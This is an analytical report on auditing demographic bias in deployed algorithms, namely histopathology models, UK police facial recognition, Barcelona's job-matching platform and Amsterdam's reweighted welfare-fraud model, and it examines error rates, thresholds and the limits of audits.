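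The demographic information in histopathology slides probably does not come only from differences between laboratories. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in a New York health system that stains and scans its slides centrally. Their networks predicted sex with an average AUROC across organs of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. Results varied greatly between organs, with an AUROC for sex of 0.97 in stomach tissue and 0.59 in the pancreas.

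Balancing demographic groups in training lowered these averages by less than 0.02, and comparing only patients with similar diagnoses had a similarly small effect. A developer who balances a pathology dataset can therefore expect the slides to reveal almost as much about patients as before. Chen and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use this information.

*Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, from Mass General Brigham, describes a 2024 study in which standard pathology models performed differently across demographic groups and larger foundation models only partly reduced the differences. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, by Caruso, reports on a Harvard-led study from December 2025 that tested four models on 20 types of cancer. The models performed unequally across groups in about 29% of the diagnostic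 tasks. Some gaps remained even when the groups had similar numbers of samples. The researchers suspect that the models also learned from differences in how common each cancer was, and from mutations that are more frequent in some populations.

Their fix, FAIR-Path, trains a model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups, and it reduced the gaps by about 88%. The slides came from many institutions, which makes the result more convincing than one from a single hospital, but it does not show how large the gaps would be at a hospital outside the collection. The team's next step was to work with institutions in other countries, where patients and laboratory methods differ.

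## Audits of systems in use

Most of the hospital studies tested models on archived images, without the doctors and routines that determine what happens to a patient. An audit of a system in use can come closer to showing how the system affects people, but the auditor usually cannot retrain it to test an explanation for its failures.

### The UK police face search

UK police forces can compare a face from a shop camera or a doorbell with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the search software, and published the results in December 2025 as the NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

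The software, made by Cognitec, scores every photograph in the database for similarity to the submitted image. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs above a threshold. It can miss the right person or return somebody else.

NPL used images of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. These searches give the false positive identification rate:

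FPIR = searches that return anyone above the threshold / all searches for people who are not in the database

At a threshold of 0.80, this rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The overall rates of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men don't show how much of the difference comes from Black women, since the sexes did not differ significantly among Asian or white subjects.

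Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 95% interval around 9.9% runs from about 5% to 15%. The standard error of the figure for white subjects is as large as the figure itself, as would be expected if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches. The gap is clearly large, but a ratio such as "100 times higher" is much less certain than it sounds.

A search that returns ten wrong people counts only once in the rate. The rate also differs from the chance that a match is wrong, because that chance depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, and the woman they are looking for is in the database in 100 of them. At the rates NPL measured, about 99 of those 100 searches would return the right woman, and about 89 of the other 900 would return only wrong people. Nearly half of the searches that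 returned anyone would therefore return only wrong people. For white women, the share would be about 1%.

The groups in these figures describe the person in the submitted image, but a false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns. These two people usually belong to the same group. NPL therefore estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top match if the submitted images followed the ethnic and sex profile of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 7% of the people in the submitted images and 27% of the false top matches, while White men would make up 69% of the people in the submitted images and 29% of the false top matches.

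This estimate still assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, which makes the algorithm's behaviour easier to compare but doesn't match the real database. If custody photographs follow the same arrest figures, the real database has about 13 million photographs of white men and 190,000 of Black women. Each extra photograph is another chance of a false match, so at the same threshold false matches should be more common than in the test, especially for groups with many photographs. The gap in police work could therefore be quite different from the one NPL measured.

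### Why the threshold changes the gap

The next table shows how the error rates changed with the threshold. The second column gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the others give the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
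| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The software gives wrong matches higher scores in searches for Black people than in searches for white people. The best wrong match scored above 0.70 in 51.0% of searches for Black subjects and 11.6% of searches for white subjects. The threshold determines how much this difference affects the matches that police receive. A threshold of 0.90 excludes every wrong match in the test, so the gap between groups is zero. With no threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong match. The gap is then also zero, but this is a form of levelling down because the rate of wrong matches is 100% for every group.

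At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed more people who were in the database than at lower thresholds. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. NPL considers a false match more serious here than a missed one, since a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match has little effect on the person in the image. At 0.85, the software found 96.8% of Black subjects and 96.9% of white subjects, and the differences in false matches between groups were too small to be significant.

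### The dispute over raising it

Police chiefs learned of the gap in September 2024. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

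At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches that return a possible suspect. The percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of the correct matches. Police probably lost more leads partly because many of those leads were wrong, and partly because correct matches score lower on the poorer images used in real investigations. NPL's volunteers were in focus with their whole faces visible, and NPL warns in its report that the threshold may need adjusting for images of other quality. The council could have examined a sample of matches scoring between the old and new thresholds to find out how many were correct.

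The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. However, the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In NPL's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps were large. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

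The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts. NPL did not test these checks. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

Oversight bodies were also poorly placed to discover the bias. Ministers heard about it in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, learned of it more than a year later and complained about the delay in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Elected police commissioners, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, objected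 that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework".

### The replacement algorithm and the inspection

The Home Office had by then bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports its results on the same volunteers. The new algorithm's scores use a different scale. The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a right one was 3,981, so the algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981.

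Differences between groups reappeared outside this range. With the threshold high enough to miss 5% of people in the database, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. But the gaps in false matches were much smaller than the old software's, even at a similar overall error rate:

| False positive identification rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
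| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

None of the Idemia differences in this table was statistically significant. NPL counts a system as equitable if it finds no significant difference, so here too a small sample makes a system more likely to pass. Even if none of 60 Black women has a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The result also applies only to clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. The Home Office says it will use the findings to choose the settings for the new service, and those choices will partly determine whether the gap returns.

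The UK Home Office's Cognitec software dates from 2020. Cognitec has updated it several times since, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recorded improvements, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST regularly tests face recognition software from many companies. Its latest one-to-one results still show differences between demographic groups, even as the leading products change, Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

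In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A police search makes about 19 million such comparisons, so an error rate of one in a million, which would be excellent at a passport gate, would produce an average of about 19 false matches per search. A buyer therefore cannot tell directly from one-to-one results how much error rates will differ between groups in a large search, and needs a test of the particular product at the intended database size and threshold.

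The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected people. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them, and in a small number of cases officers relied on them too heavily. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Human checks therefore may not correct the software's errors.

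That inspection covered what the software did and how people used it. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) asks forces to test routinely for bias from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on watchlists. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces government plans for an independent watchdog.

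### Shortlists in Barcelona

Unlike NPL, which tested software without its users, Galdón-Clavell studied a system in use in Barcelona, with records of what happened to candidates but no access to the software's workings. The city's employment service, Barcelona Activa, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. A staff member turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters, and the platform returns matching profiles. The staff member then chooses the shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

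Each of the audit's roughly 497,000 records pairs a candidate with a vacancy, and they run from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, well above the four-fifths benchmark. The picture changed when Galdón-Clavell divided the shortlisting data by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
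|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, the ratio was 1.01. Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs. In 15 of 20 sectors, women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men were.

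The ratio of 0.786 is just below 0.8, and including the 24% of records without a gender could easily raise it to that threshold. Suppose 24% of women in the middle salary band have no recorded gender. If these women were shortlisted at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 7.4% for women with a recorded gender, and the rate for men stayed the same, the ratio would reach 0.80. The published counts also conflict. Galdón-Clavell reports more than 240,000 records each for women and men, but if 24% of records lacked a gender, only about 378,000 in total would have one.

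The p-values, many below 0.001, are probably too small, because the same person can appear in many pairings and the usual tests treat each pairing as independent. Still, a difference of two percentage points over so many records is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The evidence for small groups is weaker. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but the non-binary rate is based on 285 records, of which about ten were shortlisted. None of these candidates reached an employer. That alone means little, because even among Spanish candidates only about 0.5% of pairings got that far. At that rate, only one or two of the 285 would be expected to reach an employer.

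The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while both rates fell from about 18% to 9%. An audit of a single year could have found a serious problem or almost none, depending on the year. Galdón-Clavell therefore argues, reasonably, for continuous monitoring, but works for Eticas, which carries out audits and would benefit from more demand for them.

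All of these figures are selection rates. The records do not show who was suitable for a job, so the audit could not compare error rates among equally suitable women and men. They also lack candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that the gap in full-time jobs cannot reflect candidates' preferences, because staff choose the matches. But staff may take candidates' stated availability into account, and differences in experience could also explain the gap.

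### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues (2024), who looked for published audits from 391 employers and found them for only about 20 (5%). Of the published audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8.

This high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law or does not use a tool that the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), also cited by Galdón-Clavell, examined 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

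Even a complete set of these audits would miss a lot. The law covers the automated tool but not the vacancy, the choice of keywords or the person who makes the shortlist. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to overall selection rates would have passed the Barcelona system. Impact ratios also do not measure errors, so the classifier that relied only on chest drains would have passed.

### From a gap to its cause

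Neither the police test nor the Barcelona audit shows that a spurious feature caused the gap. In the police test, the software may have learned from too few photographs of Black women, or it may give too much weight to something that many people share, such as a hairstyle or the way a camera renders dark skin. More varied training photographs might help in either case, but a developer would need to know which features to vary. The Idemia result shows that the images alone cannot explain the old software's gap, since another algorithm had much smaller gaps on the same images.

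The cause in Barcelona is even less clear. The gap could come from the candidates' experience, the platform's matching or the judgement of staff, and Galdón-Clavell says the data are insufficient to separate these causes. Staff can filter candidates by sex and age on the platform, but nobody recorded whether or when they did. If they used the filter, retraining the matching algorithm would not remove the filter's effect.

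What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. Casper and colleagues (2024), whom Galdón-Clavell cites, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and see outputs. They call for access to the model's internals (white-box access) and to information about the system's development and use ("outside-the-box" access). The table lists what each kind of question requires.

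| Question | What the auditor needs | Police test | Barcelona audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Results with group labels | Yes | Yes, with gaps in the labels |
| Do error rates differ? | The right answer for each case | Yes | No |
| Does a suspected feature change the output? | Permission to submit altered inputs | Possible, but not tested | No |
| Does the gap shrink if the model encodes the feature less? | The model, its training data and the means to retrain it | No | No |
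| Do people correct the errors or add to them? | A record of each human decision, including rejections | No | Only the final shortlist |

Some useful tests would require only black-box access. NPL could photograph the same volunteers with different lighting and hairstyles and measure how the scores of wrong matches change. In Barcelona, an auditor could submit pairs of profiles that differ only in recorded gender and see whether the platform ranks them differently. If the rankings do not differ, the auditor could then record every profile the platform returns and compare those with the shortlists to isolate the effect of staff decisions. The Dutch student-grant audit was easier because the system used fixed rules that the auditors could read.

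Shortcut testing requires much more, since the auditor has to train many versions of the model. A vendor is unlikely to provide what the auditor needs unless a contract or law requires it, so a public body has the most influence before it buys the system. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale. But Galdón-Clavell points out that the organisation using the system holds much of the data on who applies and who is shortlisted. Barcelona Activa had those records but could not see how the platform matched candidates or whether the vendor had ever tested it for bias.

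## Amsterdam's live trial of a reweighted welfare model

Unlike the auditors of the British police search and the Barcelona platform, Amsterdam's welfare department could retrain the system it examined, because it had built that system, Smart Check, itself. The department found a gap between groups, reweighted the training data to close it, and then used the new model on people applying for benefits. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

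### The model and its training data

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first check, so that investigators would look into fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of them.

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from its input features so that staff can see what raised a score. It uses 15 features and flags an application as "investigation-worthy" if the score is above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the features include past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None is a protected attribute such as sex or nationality, and the developers tried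 to avoid proxies such as postcodes, but the features could still correlate with nationality.

*Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, describes three steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided the outcome.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, but this data had weaknesses. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The data also covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than 50% of these cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

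### One model with opposite gaps

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. In this "pre-pilot", experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | (TP + FP) / n | 34.58% | 53.04% |
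| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged share | FP / n | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The audit does not specify which test the figures come from, but the last row implies that non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which roughly matches the audit's 30% figure for the pre-pilot.

The base rates follow from two of these measures. The wrongly flagged share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who did not need investigating, so

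base rate = 1 − (wrongly flagged share / false positive rate)

This gives 1 − 13.70/25.86, or 47%, for Dutch applicants and 1 − 17.68/43.88, or 60%, for non-Dutch applicants.

Per 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model correctly flagged about 209 and wrongly flagged 137. Per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flagged about 354 and wrongly flagged 177. The model looks biased against non-Dutch people on the false positive rate, because non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order were much more likely to be flagged (177 out of 403, compared with 137 out of 530). But it looks biased against Dutch people on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were wrong (137 out of 346, compared with 177 out of 531).

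The audit's text does not give the number of people in each group. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce all the percentages are 1,599 Dutch applicants, with 553 flagged and 219 of those flags wrong, and 345 non-Dutch applicants, with 183 flagged and 61 wrong. If these are the real counts, the gap in false positive rates is 18 ± 9 points (95% interval) and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in false discovery rates is 6 ± 8 points, and the gap in the share of all applicants wrongly flagged is 4.0 ± 4.4 points, so either could be due to chance. Multiples of these counts would also fit and give narrower intervals.

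The first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one, and men at a rate 14% higher than women. When the city measured its caseworkers' errors, it found the opposite pattern, with more wrongful investigations of women and Dutch applicants.

### Why the city chose the wrongly flagged share

The city decided to equalise the wrongly flagged share across groups, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and that this burden should fall evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrow a measure, because that rate mainly reflects the efficiency of the model's predictions.

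The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) notes that this measure is useful when there is too little information about people the model did not flag. To calculate it, the city needs only the number of wrong flags in each group and the group's size.

Its drawback is that equal shares can hide different risks for applicants whose applications are in order. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would still be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order. The measure also depends on accurate labels, and Amsterdam had reason to doubt its own. The handbook's decision tree leads developers to this measure only if they trust their labels, and otherwise suggests other approaches.

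### How the reweighting worked

Among past cases labelled investigation-worthy, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. The audit does not state the weights, but their direction matches a standard formula that Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested in simulations. The formula works as follows:

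1. Sort the training cases into cells by group and label.
2. Calculate how many cases each cell would contain if the label were unrelated to the group.
3. Divide that number by the actual number to get the weight.
4. Train the model again with these weights.

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, of which 540 have a positive label:

| Nationality and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
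| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |

Before weighting, the positive share is 50% in the Western group and 70% in the non-Western group. Afterwards it is 54% in both.

For a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, Ionescu and colleagues show that the weights shift each group's log odds by

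log odds of the overall rate − log odds of the group's rate

In this example, the shift is +0.16 for Western applicants and −0.69 for non-Western ones. A Western applicant's score of 0.53 rises to 0.57, above the threshold of 0.56, while a non-Western applicant's score of 0.70 falls to 0.54, below it. The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

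Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could change its scores only through features that correlate with nationality, and would also affect anyone else with those features. The theory that the effect of weights fades concerns models that fit all their training data, which a model with 15 features and inconsistent labels is unlikely to do.

### Results before the live trial

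On the pre-pilot data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

Other gaps grew. The false discovery rate was already higher for Dutch applicants, and this gap widened substantially, as one would expect if the new model flagged more borderline Dutch applicants and fewer borderline non-Dutch ones. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting increased the difference. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. If features common among Western applicants were also common among parents, the weights would have raised parents' scores too.

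Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reducing bias against migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

The gap may also have narrowed partly because the model wrongly flagged more Western applicants. Ionescu and colleagues found a comparable effect in simulated health data. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, more misses in that group accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the missed-case gap. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the shift.

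Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another if base rates differ. This is too strong. Different base rates prevent a model with any false positives from being equal on all four measures in the first table, but several gaps can shrink together. Suppose the city had cancelled a random 22.5% of its investigations of flagged non-Dutch applicants:

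| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 18.5 points | 6.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.1 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 points | 0 |

Three gaps shrink and none grows. This would be a poor policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and misses more real problems, but it disproves the general claim. Reweighting may still often widen the gap in false discovery rates, even though different base rates alone do not make that inevitable. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, with base rates of 13.5% and 10%, reweighting reduced the gap in flagging rates from 4.1 to 2.1 points and the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1, but the published rates imply that the gap in false discovery rates grew from about 5 points to 9.

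### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran all incoming applications through the reweighted model, and its flags now affected how the city handled them. (According to the city's own pages, the pilot began in April.) The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

In the live trial, the gaps reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were about as likely to find a problem as they had been under the caseworkers.

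The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research platform. It says the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether a direct comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with.

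### Possible reasons for the reversal

Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal, because the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the pre-pilot. Something else must have contributed, such as chance or a difference between the two tests in the applicants or in how staff judged them.

The applicants could plausibly have changed. The weights apply a fixed correction for a difference between groups in the training data. If the groups differed less in the summer of 2023, that correction would be too large and would produce a gap in the opposite direction. The recovered base rates of 47% and 60% also suggest that the pre-pilot data may have contained an unusually large share of suspicious cases. If so, good results on those data were weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary applicants.

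Biased labels could have caused the original gap. Suppose problems are equally common in two groups, but caseworkers investigate people in the second group only on strong grounds. If they find problems with 45 of the 100 people they investigate in the first group and 42 of the 70 in the second, the positive shares are 45% and 60%, and a model trained on these cases would learn that the second group is riskier. This would fit Amsterdam's results, since caseworkers wrongly investigated non-Dutch people less often and the first model wrongly flagged them more often. Caseworkers may also have wrongly labelled more non-Dutch people as investigation-worthy, as Lighthouse Reports suggests. Either way, the weights would have adjusted for a difference that partly reflected the caseworkers' decisions.

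Labels could also have affected the pilot directly, because investigators decide whether a flag was wrong and may judge a case differently when it affects someone's benefits. In the pilot, the groups with more wrong flags were those that caseworkers had wrongly investigated more often, so staff judgements may have contributed.

The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. If half of the training cases are positive, a score at the threshold of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application needs investigating. If only 7% of applications needed it and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%, and the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for it to mean a 56% chance again. The 7% is a rough guide, because it is the share of beneficiaries whom caseworkers flagged, not the share of applicants who had real problems.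 Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix but does not think it explains the reversal. The threshold could still have contributed, since the size of a gap can depend on it, as in the police face search.

Chance could account for much of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, about the rate for Dutch applicants in the first test. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the difference would be 3.1 ± 3.5 percentage points, compatible with no real difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 ± 4.1 points, just large enough to be significant. For nationality, gaps of up to about 4.5 points in either direction would be unsurprising if 18% of applicants were non-Dutch, as in the inferred counts, and the true rate of wrongful flags was 14% in both groups.

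The available evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. The city could run the original model on the pilot applications. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the reweighting would not be to blame. Because the model adds up contributions from its features, the city could also compare each feature's average contribution between groups to see which features drove the gap.

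### Limits of the audit and the end of the project

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. More seriously, the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were similar.

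In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pace of the three-month pilot, that would have brought the total to about 8,000 applications and narrowed the interval for the nationality gap from about ±4.5 points to about ±2.

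The city council agreed the following April to end the project, and caseworkers went back to making the first check themselves. The city had found that caseworkers' decisions were biased against women and Dutch applicants, but it had not tried to correct this systematically. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
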